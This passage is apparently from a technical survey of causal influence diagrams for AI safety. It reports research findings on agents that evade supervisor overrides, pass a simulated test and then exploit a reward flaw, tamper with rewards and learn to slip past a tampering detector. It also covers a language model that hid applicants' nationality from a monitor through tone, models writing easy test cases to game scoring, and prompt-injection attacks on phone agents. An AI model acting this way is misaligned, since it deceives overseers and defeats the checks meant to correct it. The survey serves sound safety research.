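Kenton and colleagues propose to settle such disputes by experiment. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A profit-seeking firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

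By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent either. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather. But the thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The same applies to most reinforcement learning systems. A frozen policy does not adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

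Kenton and colleagues represent this on a graph by giving every variable $V$ a *mechanism variable* $\tilde V$, which determines how $V$ depends on its parents. The mechanism variable of a decision is the agent's policy. Changing $V$ alters a single outcome after the agent has settled on a policy, whereas the agent can learn about a change to $\tilde V$, the rule that produces such outcomes, and adapt.

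Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Its decision $D$ is whether to go left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability $p$ its final position $X$ is the square it chose, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q$ and on the left otherwise, and the mouse gets a utility $U$ of 1 for reaching it. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$.

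| $p$ | $q$ | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

The mouse's policy $\tilde D$ depends on both $p$ and $q$, which are the mechanism variables $\tilde X$ and $\tilde U$. To find out which variable is the decision and which the goal, the experimenter proceeds as follows:

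1. Hold every variable fixed except two, and vary one of them. If the other changes, draw an arrow. Do this for all pairs, including mechanism variables.
2. For each arrow $\tilde W \to \tilde V$ between mechanisms, make the children of $W$ ignore it. If $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$, then $W$ may matter for its own sake.
3. Make the children of $V$ ignore it instead. If $\tilde V$ now stops responding to $\tilde W$, then $V$ was adapting for the sake of its effects. Call an arrow that passes both checks *terminal*.
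4. Label $V$ a decision if a terminal arrow leads into $\tilde V$, and label $W$ a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of $\tilde W$. Assign variables connected by terminal arrows to the same agent.

If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. The arrow from $\tilde X$ is therefore not terminal, and position is only a means of getting the cheese. The arrow from $\tilde U$ passes both checks, so getting the cheese is the mouse's utility and $D$ is its decision. For the actor-critic system, the same procedure finds two decisions with separate utilities, which corrects the first modeller's mistake.

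### What the experiment can miss

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change of mechanism and that the experimenter can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule. If a system adapts only through training, the experimenter must retrain it for each change, which is practical mainly in simulations that need little compute.

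The procedure fails in some cases that matter for safety. In an assistance game, for example, a person and a robot share one utility, and the procedure labels them as a single agent.

The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a blueprint determines how a thermometer works, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out correctness. Kenton and colleagues accept all three answers as reasonable descriptions, so a modeller cannot use the experiment to choose which variables to start with.

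Mechanism variables also show that the recommender diagram in *Agent Incentives* is incomplete if the click predictor learns from past users. The way posts change opinions then affects the predictor, and the predictor affects the policy, but the ordinary diagram has neither arrow. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis can be trusted only when no mechanism except an agent's policy depends on other mechanisms. They say the example casts doubt on applications of the method, including the work on reward tampering, unambitious agents and path-specific objectives.

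Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, also redraw a diagram from Langlois and Everitt's 2021 paper, in which people can override an agent's actions. The original had an information link from the override to the policy, which could suggest that the agent sees the override before it acts. In the new version, the policy adapts to the rule for overriding, but the agent does not see individual overrides before it acts. Kenton and colleagues describe this as an example about redirectability, which makes the Langlois and Everitt paper a stronger candidate for what *Agent Incentives* meant by the word.

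### The environment, the training process and the agent's model

A diagram can describe the environment where people use a system, the process that trained it, or the system's own model of the world. For example, the developers of the system that forecasts stock prices might train it on old records before traders start using its answers.

| What the diagram describes | Does the answer affect the later price? |
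|---|---|
| The environment in use | Yes, because traders act on the answer |
| The training process | No, because the prices were already on record |
| The system's own model | It depends on what the system has learned |

Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on prices that its forecasts did not affect to keep acting as if its forecasts had no effect. Any influence on the price would then be a side effect. If the developers later retrain the system on prices that its forecasts have moved, the training diagram gains an arrow from forecast to price, and training can then favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

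Holtman's guarantee concerns the model his agent plans with, while BoMAI's diagram describes the real room. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman suggests drawing other safety proposals with two diagrams as well, to show more explicitly what the machine learning part of the agent does.

### Must a capable agent have an accurate model?

If capable agents had to learn the true causal structure of their environment, a correct diagram of that environment would also describe their beliefs. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from its policy.

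The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose it rains on 80% of days, and an optimal agent carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. We tell the agent that a machine will keep the sky dry with probability $1 - r$. The chance of rain is now $0.8r$, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home once $r$ falls below 0.625. An observer who sees only this switch can calculate the original chance of rain as $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. For almost all such problems, an observer can mix interventions on other variables in the same way to recover the causal graph of everything upstream of the agent's utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to its losses, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

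The theorem requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. It also covers only tasks, such as classification, in which the decision does not affect utility through other variables in the environment. In those tasks the agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive on any of these variables. Richens and Everitt use this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs and expect to be able to lift it.

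Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat agents that do act on their environment. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ subgoals, to be reached in order. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, one can extract an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's policy with

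$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The extraction method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which one it pursues. For example, we could ask it to try an action 50 times and get a certain result either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. If the agent switches goals when $k$ is about 15, its policy implies a probability of about 0.3 for that result.

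For an agent that always performs optimally ($\delta = 0$) on goals with up to 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1 when the true probability is 0.5. When the true probability is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. So the theorem does not imply that the agent knows about a rare outcome, such as a one-in-a-hundred chance that a cleaning robot's movement will disable a camera. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of that probability would take goals with almost 20,000 subgoals.

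Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals about only the immediate result of its next action without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Their theorem for longer goals assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules never change, that the agent observes it fully, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act randomly, and to less general agents.

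Given these theorems, a very capable agent is less likely to have badly wrong beliefs about its surroundings, but the theorems do not identify its goal. In the 2025 theorem, the environment has no reward function and the tester supplies the goals. Two agents could therefore have equally accurate world-models while one values the number an operator types and the other values the number stored in memory. The theorems also show only that someone could compute a model from the agent's policy, not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

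### Several decisions and several agents

Most of the definitions so far concern a single decision. When an agent makes several decisions and forgets earlier ones, we may not be able to solve them one at a time. Suppose an agent puts a key in one of two drawers in the morning, looks in one drawer in the evening, and succeeds if the drawers match. If it remembers which drawer it used, we can work out the best evening rule first and then the best morning rule. If it forgets, the best rule for each decision depends on the rule for the other, so we can't work out either one first.

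In terms of mechanism variables, the two policies now form a cycle. A diagram has *sufficient recall* if no agent's own policies form such a cycle. In 2022, Chris van Merwijk, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt published a complete graphical test for value of information in diagrams with several decisions. The test requires sufficient recall, so it doesn't cover a forgetful agent.

With several agents, what is best for one depends on what the others do. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road do equally well if both keep left or both keep right, so neither has a policy that is best whatever the other does. Incentives defined by "every optimal policy" must then be redefined using equilibria, in which each agent responds optimally to the others. Kenton and colleagues think a useful definition would have to capture influence that agents exert jointly, as the actor and critic do.

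The incentive definitions draw on work by Lewis Hammond and colleagues on *causal games*, which extend causal influence diagrams to several agents. That work distinguishes interventions made before agents choose their policies from interventions made afterwards. For example, firms can adapt to a tax if the government announces it before they set their prices, but if it imposes the tax without warning, their prices stay the same until they can reconsider.

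*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* addresses limited memory in a single agent. Benthall and Lujan (2026) extend the SCIM with explicit limits on what an agent can choose and with open inputs that let modellers join small models into larger ones. They then repeat the model over time. In the usual model of an agent that sees only part of its environment, the agent updates its beliefs rationally. Benthall and Lujan instead model how memories form, so an agent can be penalised for remembering and can choose what to forget. The weight it gives to future rewards can also vary. The framework can therefore describe forgetful and impatient agents precisely, but Benthall and Lujan designed it for economic simulation and efficient planning, and it does not provide the missing incentive tests.

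### Structure that changes, and where utilities belong

A diagram has a fixed set of nodes and arrows. If an arrow might appear later, a cautious modeller has to draw it from the start, but every added arrow rules out conclusions that depended on its absence. Some changes can become variables, as the changing reward function did in the tampering diagrams, but others are harder to include. Everitt and colleagues mention a system that pursues a goal at first but becomes less goal-directed after modifying itself or breaking down. A diagram that gives it the same utility throughout would misdescribe its later behaviour.

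The modeller also has to decide which variables should affect utility. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a rule that ties this decision to the causal graph. He defines the value of $x$ given $y$ as what $x$ adds once $y$ is present:

$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y).$$

His rule is that once we know a variable's direct effects, how much we value it should depend on nothing else except its causes. Suppose an antibiotic affects a patient only by relieving symptoms and perhaps causing an adverse reaction. A risk factor for the reaction matters when we decide whether to prescribe the drug. But if we know whether the symptoms will improve and whether the reaction will occur, the risk factor should not change how we value the drug.

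The rule applies only if the graph includes every shared effect of its variables. If orange juice and a medicine together cause a nasty side effect, leaving that effect out would make their values look independent. Modellers who discover such an effect can use the rule to find which parts of the utility function to revise. Vassend also proposes an algorithm that uses the rule to build influence diagrams. This should help people describe what they want from a system. But the rule is a standard for rational valuation, and a trained agent's implemented reward function may violate it.

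### How strong is an incentive?

A diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a developer cannot use it to predict how readily an agent will learn the behaviour in training. In the mouse example, suppose the floor is so icy that $p = 0.51$. The mouse then has a 50.8% chance of getting the cheese if it goes right and a 49.2% chance if it goes left. Going right is still optimal, and the diagram is unchanged. But a mouse learning by trial and error might need thousands of attempts to notice the difference, while with $p = 0.75$ a few dozen would probably be enough.

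One could measure the strength of an instrumental control incentive by the change in utility that defines it. For the recommender that showed provocative posts, resetting the user's opinion lowered the click rate from 0.8 to 0.4. But multiplying every reward by 100 would multiply this difference by 100 without changing what the system should do. The ratio of the two rates avoids that problem, and here it is one half. It still depends on which alternative post we use for comparison, and calculating it requires the functions behind the diagram as well as the arrows. It also doesn't measure how easily training can discover the behaviour.

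### Language models that draw their own diagrams

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, use the diagrams differently, by asking a language model to draw a CID of its task before it acts. The model adds nodes and arrows by calling functions, and labels each utility node as concerning helpfulness or safety. A program checks the diagram for errors such as cycles. The researchers then put a text version of the diagram into the model's prompt and tell the model to use it to anticipate the consequences of its actions. The model can revise the diagram after each step.

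The tests covered four models from 2024. One benchmark, RedCode-Exec, contains 4,050 cases in which a coding agent receives a harmful program or a request to write one. The table gives the percentage of cases each model refused.

| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | With a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8 | 30.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9 | 26.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |
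| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

Another benchmark has agents operate a simulated phone. In one task, the user asks the agent to share the latest message, which contains a verification code. GPT-4o with a safety prompt noted that it should not share sensitive information, and then shared the message. With a diagram that included a privacy violation as a utility node, it asked for the user's consent. Across the high-risk phone tasks, GPT-4o with a diagram refused 80% of the time, but only 37% if it could not revise the diagram during the task. Revision made almost no difference on RedCode-Exec, where the danger is usually visible from the start.

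The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. Some models also completed fewer harmless phone tasks, partly because they asked for permission before reading messages. On a third benchmark, made up of openly harmful requests such as fraud, the improvement over a safety prompt was smaller.

The experiments do not show that the causal arrows were responsible for the gains. The diagram also gives the model an explicit list of possible harms, which the model updates as it works, and Hahm and colleagues did not compare the diagram with an equally detailed list without arrows. The diagram also may not describe the model's own incentives, because the prompt tells the model to include safety as a goal.

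An attacker can also mislead a model into drawing the wrong diagram. In ten phone tasks, a message or post contained hidden instructions, such as an order to transfer money. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with diagrams and one with the safety prompt. With diagrams, Gemini resisted one and Qwen resisted three. Hahm and colleagues found that the attacker's text sometimes led Gemini and Qwen to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

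## What trained agents do when tampering or resistance pays

The incentive definitions describe optimal policies, but designers get whatever policy their training algorithm produces. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares several common algorithms in environments where a supervisor can override the agent. Although all the agents faced the same rewards and rules, some learned to evade the supervisor and others ignored the overrides.

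### How four algorithms treat an override

The *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one element to a Markov decision process (MDP), a function $\mathcal{P}_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ that gives the probability that the agent actually takes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the policy picks $a$. The two differ when a supervisor sometimes stops the agent or when a motor is damaged. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and blocks the agent if something looks wrong.

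An agent can avoid overrides by steering towards states where they are rarer, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also adopt a policy that gets past the supervisor, such as a network that falsely looks easy to interpret. Langlois and Everitt call a reason to do the first an *adversarial state incentive* and a reason to do the second an *adversarial policy incentive*. Both involve a response incentive on $\mathcal{P}_A$, since an agent that evades overrides must change its policy when the rule for overriding changes.

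Evolution strategies are algorithms that try out whole policies and favour those that collect the most reward. They ignore how the environment works in between, so an override counts like any other obstacle, and both incentives are possible. Q-learning instead estimates a value for each action in each state, using the equation

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right],$$

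where $s'$ is the next state. The function $\mathcal{P}_A$ does not appear in it. Its solution is therefore the best policy for a world without overrides, even if the agent has only ever experienced a world with them.

As an invented example, suppose that an agent can reach a goal worth 10 points through a corridor where a supervisor stops it half the time, ending the episode with 0 points. Taking a detour to disable the supervisor's switch lowers the score by 1 point. When the supervisor stops the agent, Q-learning lowers its estimate for "stop", because that is the action the agent took. Its estimate for "walk on" stays at 10, because it updates that estimate only when the agent walks on. Q-learning values the corridor by its best action, so it compares 10 points for the direct route with 9 for the detour and leaves the switch alone. An evolution strategy compares the average scores the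 two policies actually get, 5 and 9, and disables the switch.

SARSA replaces the maximum in the equation with the value of the agent's next action, which is ambiguous when actions can be overridden. *Virtual SARSA* uses the action the policy selects and learns the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical SARSA* uses the action the agent actually takes, so it values the corridor at 5 and makes the detour. However, it doesn't account for a possible override at the current step, so it can have an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive.

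In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues suggested that agents take account of overrides if they learn "on-policy", meaning from the value of the policy they are following. Virtual SARSA learns on-policy but ignores overrides, so this explanation cannot be right.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual SARSA converge to the policies described here if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A supervisor who always blocks some action violates that condition. Empirical SARSA may not converge, because its equations sometimes have no solution.

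A diagram of the real environment allows both adversarial incentives, no matter which algorithm trains the agent. Langlois and Everitt therefore diagram the problem that each algorithm is in effect solving. For Q-learning and virtual SARSA, that diagram has no arrow from $\mathcal{P}_A$ to the actions, so neither incentive is possible.

### A supervisor who tests the agent in simulation

In the main experiment, the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the task properly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

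All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result. The averages in the table follow from the rewards and the 10% chance of a swap, without discounting.

| Policy | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
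| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy finds the highest-reward policy, which behaves well in the test and exploits the flaw afterwards. Q-learning does worst, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it exploits the flaw where the supervisor can see it and learn that the reward function needs fixing.

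Ignoring overrides is not always safe. In another small grid world, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent disables an off switch. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random and it struggles to reach its goal. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Each algorithm gets one case wrong because it treats the supervisor's interference and the effects of the whisky in the same way.

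Designers can sometimes separate the two cases by choosing what the algorithm records. If it records the move the agent chose while drunk instead of the move it made, the algorithm treats the stumbling as part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the interference depends on what the policy does in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor who tests the policy in simulation.

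The proofs apply to algorithms that store a separate value for each action in each state. Even in the small off-switch grid, individual runs of virtual SARSA fluctuated between strategies late in training, so a designer who relied on its indifference would need to check the trained policy.

### Rewards that the agent can pick up and carry

Ordinary simulators cannot show reward tampering, because they deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional platform that instead stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks. Moving one block in a pair corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

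The platform separates the feedback the agent learns from and the true reward, which measures how well the agent did. The difference between the number written to the blocks and the number read from them shows how much corruption has occurred. But Kumar and colleagues have no principled way to distinguish an agent that is trying to tamper from one that fails to keep the blocks in place, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

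*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested several agent designs on the platform. The agent earns 1 point for each small apple it collects. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 points and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples before opening the door. An agent with standard rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, because moving them changed its observed reward far more than collecting apples did. It tampered in 78% of episodes and averaged a true return of 1.0. A baseline agent that learned from the true reward, through a channel it could not affect, averaged 14.8, though it still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes.

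They also trained a network to detect tampering, penalised the agent when the network detected it, and ended the episode if the network put the probability of tampering above 50%. When they tested the detector on another agent, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off.

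We can't infer from these results how often agents will tamper elsewhere, because REALab makes tampering easy and very rewarding. Kumar and colleagues expect the risk to grow as agents become more capable and as single actions have larger effects. It also grows when the agent has to interact with the source of its feedback to do its task, as an assistant does when it talks all day to the person who rates it.

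### Asking about one action and taking another

Uesato and colleagues propose first replacing rewards with *approval*. The supervisor rates each action by its overall merits, including its later consequences, so the agent chooses the action with the highest rating now and ignores future ratings. This removes every path through later states to later feedback, so the agent has no reason to walk towards the blocks to move them.

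Under approval training, there is still a causal path from an action to its own rating. Agents trained this way gathered apples until their route brought them next to a block, then picked up the block.

*Decoupled approval* removes this path too. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other, and the training algorithm uses the rating only to adjust the probability of the rated action.

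Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves a rating of 0 but adds 100 to the rating the agent then reads. It chooses each action half the time.

| Action the rating is about | Rating if the agent worked | Rating if the agent tampered | Average when decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 101 | 51 |
| Tamper | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Without decoupling, the agent always asks about the action it takes, so working scores 1 and tampering scores 100. With decoupling, tampering raises both averages equally, so working still averages 1 point more than tampering.

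The general argument concerns policy gradients, a training method that makes an action more probable if it gets good feedback. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the deserved rating and $c_{s'}$ the corruption in the state $s'$ that follows the action it takes. The expected adjustment to the policy's parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right].$$

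The agent draws the two actions independently, so the part due to corruption equals $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$. The second factor is zero because a policy cannot make all its actions more probable at once. On average, training therefore moves the policy in the same direction as it would without corruption. In the diagram, no arrow leads from the question to the blocks.

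| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard rewards with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline with protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The better decoupled agent tampered no more often than the baseline, and its return was about 7% lower. Most of the improvement in return came from approval, not from decoupling. The approval agents also had an advantage over the standard agent, because the simulated supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would know less and have to rate actions without seeing their results.

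The argument also assumes that corruption changes all ratings in a state by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues accept is often unrealistic. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise their own ratings. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method could still work if the agent rarely takes these actions during training, but they do not prove it.

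The Q-learning version needs a correction because it gets feedback on some actions more often than others. Without that correction, the agent tampered in 19% of episodes instead of 12%, with the same feedback function. Uesato and colleagues conclude that knowing the feedback is not enough to know what an algorithm optimises. This is a problem for anyone who draws a causal influence diagram by labelling the reward function "utility".

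### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep approval and the short horizon but not the decoupling, and test the result on language models. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Their target is *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps together earn reward for an undesired strategy and neither would be enough alone. When choosing action $A_t$, an ordinary agent and a MONA agent maximise the expected values of

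$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \geq t} \gamma^{j-t} r_j, \qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_t + r^A_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what happens next.

In the diagram of ordinary training, a path runs from each action through later states to later rewards. In MONA's diagram, the later rewards are no longer utilities for the present decision, so these paths don't reach a utility. Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical test from *Agent Incentives* to show that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. It can still have an instrumental control incentive on the approval, so it may gain by making the present step look better than it is. BoMAI is similarly short-sighted, but over a whole episode instead of a single step.

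The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning using identical rewards. The two methods differed only in whether training gave earlier steps credit for later rewards. Two of the three tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024.

In the first test, the model writes ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program that has to pass them. Another model rates whether each test case is valid and correct, but not whether the set is thorough. For example, if the program has to decide whether a triangle is isosceles and all ten test cases use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "True" will pass. Ordinary training led the model to write easy test cases like these, and it scored well on them but badly on separate, high-quality tests. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA model scored lower than the ordinarily trained model on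 its own test cases and higher on the separate ones.

MONA removed the advantage of easy test cases but did not reward thorough ones, since the rating ignored thoroughness. The model therefore presumably kept more of its existing habits. The experimenters had also told the model to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement during training, and they believe this affected what it tried.

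In the next test, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approves or rejects it after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The experimenters built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right answer 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor's penalties were almost zero. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher, the rewritten version described the finances as sound. When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English", it described the same income and expenses as leaving very little to spare.

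Changing nationalities in this way greatly reduced the ordinary model's score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The change made no difference to the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality.

The third test used a grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode is meant to end when the camera detects the first box falling in. An agent with a long horizon blocked the camera's view and pushed in both boxes. A MONA agent with accurate approval pushed in one. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

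### What the short horizon costs, and where it fails

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training, because it does not try to maximise the total. When the measure is right, less reward means worse performance. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who scored each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent is optimal if the approval equals the true value of playing optimally afterwards. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from there, the agent does at least as well as the expert. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought developers could still detect and fix.

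The protection disappears if approval depends on what actually happens. In one version of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and its decision served as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. The diagram for this version has a path from the rewritten application through the decision to the approval. Asking better forecasters can also reopen the path, though less obviously. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the rewritten application without knowing why the prediction was high.

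MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering a user in a single reply. In the programming test, the model could still write a program that looks up each expected answer instead of solving the problem.

Designers could shorten the horizon further by dividing the work into smaller steps, but each step would then give the overseer less to judge and the agent less room to find a good plan. Even with perfect training, Farquhar and colleagues cannot guarantee that a short-sighted agent will avoid a trick that takes several steps, because the preparation may happen to earn immediate reward.

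### Tampering or gaming?

Tampering changes the process that produces the reward, while gaming exploits a flaw in that process. Blocking the camera is tampering with an input, and moving REALab's blocks corrupts the reward itself. The loan model was gaming because it left the monitor and the scoring unchanged and used a signal that the monitor failed to detect, even though the monitor received everything the model wrote. A program that looks up the expected answers is also gaming its tests.

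The easy test cases are harder to classify. They are part of the function that scores the program, and the model chose them to make that score easy to earn, which suggests tampering. But the designers had asked the model to write test cases, and each one it wrote was correct. If the reward function was meant to work only when the tests were thorough, the model broke that condition, but nobody had told the overseer to check for thoroughness.

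Williams and colleagues trained language models on simulated users' ratings, and the models both tampered with an input to the ratings and gamed them. Telling a user that a failed booking had succeeded was input tampering, because it gave false information to the person producing the rating. Encouraging theft in a user who wanted encouragement was gaming, because the user saw the reply as it was and liked it.

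Whether MONA prevents one of these behaviours depends on how many steps the behaviour needs to earn reward, not on whether it is tampering or gaming. MONA removed the reward for blocking the camera (tampering) and for hiding nationality (gaming) because both needed several steps. It would not remove the reward for the false booking message, which could earn reward within a single reply.

### Do trained agents pursue reward?

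Alexander Turner argues in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent's behaviour without being the agent's goal. If so, a diagram that treats reward as the agent's utility may describe the behaviour that training encourages but not what the trained agent is trying to do.

Trained agents do not always maximise reward. Langlois and Everitt point out that many algorithms systematically fail to do so when someone overrides the agent's actions, and their Q-learning agents kept trying to exploit a flaw that lost them 3 points nearly every time. The CoinRun agent also ran past the coin that had earned it reward in training.

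An accident in the loan experiment provides further support. In one run, the experimenters reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality, and that this limited what it tried during training. They also warn that penalising whatever a monitor catches can train a model to hide its behaviour. The REALab detector is better evidence for this than the loan monitor, because the loan model hid nationality even without a penalty for mentioning it.

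In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues expected models that bid against each other in repeated auctions to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. The models began to do this and received more reward, but then went back to bidding up to their limits. The experimenters attribute this to the learning set-up, which was more complicated than in the other tests. Even so, training did not reliably produce the behaviour that earned more reward.

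By contrast, standard agents in REALab tampered in most episodes, evolution strategies learned to deceive the simulated overseer, and language models found two-step tricks that nobody had suggested. We would expect these results if agents try to maximise reward, but also if reward only reinforces behaviour. The agents met opportunities to tamper during training, and because tampering brought more reward, training made it more frequent, which could happen whether or not the agents wanted reward.

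Separating the two explanations would require giving a trained agent an unfamiliar way to tamper. REALab could be used for such a test. Uesato and colleagues stored the reward only in pairs of blocks, but REALab can also store it in the direction a single block faces. An agent that had learned to carry blocks might keep carrying them when only turning them would help, which would suggest a habit. If it instead read the changing number and turned the block without further training, it would more plausibly be pursuing the reward.

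Much of the protection from designs that remove a path holds whether or not the agent cares about feedback. If an act of tampering cannot improve the feedback on that same act, training has no tendency to reinforce it. Uesato and colleagues use this idea in one of their definitions, which says that a method has *aligned update incentives* if, in every state, its expected update never lowers the approval that the agent's actions deserve. The definition describes the direction of training and does not attribute a goal to the agent.

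But a language model has learned a great deal before this kind of training begins. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a "character" from elsewhere may pursue tricks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, and they cite Richard Ngo's concern that a model trained on short horizons might still learn to plan ahead. If the model already has a plan, removing the path does not eliminate it, and the overseer would have to recognise the plan from its individual steps and approve none that advance it.
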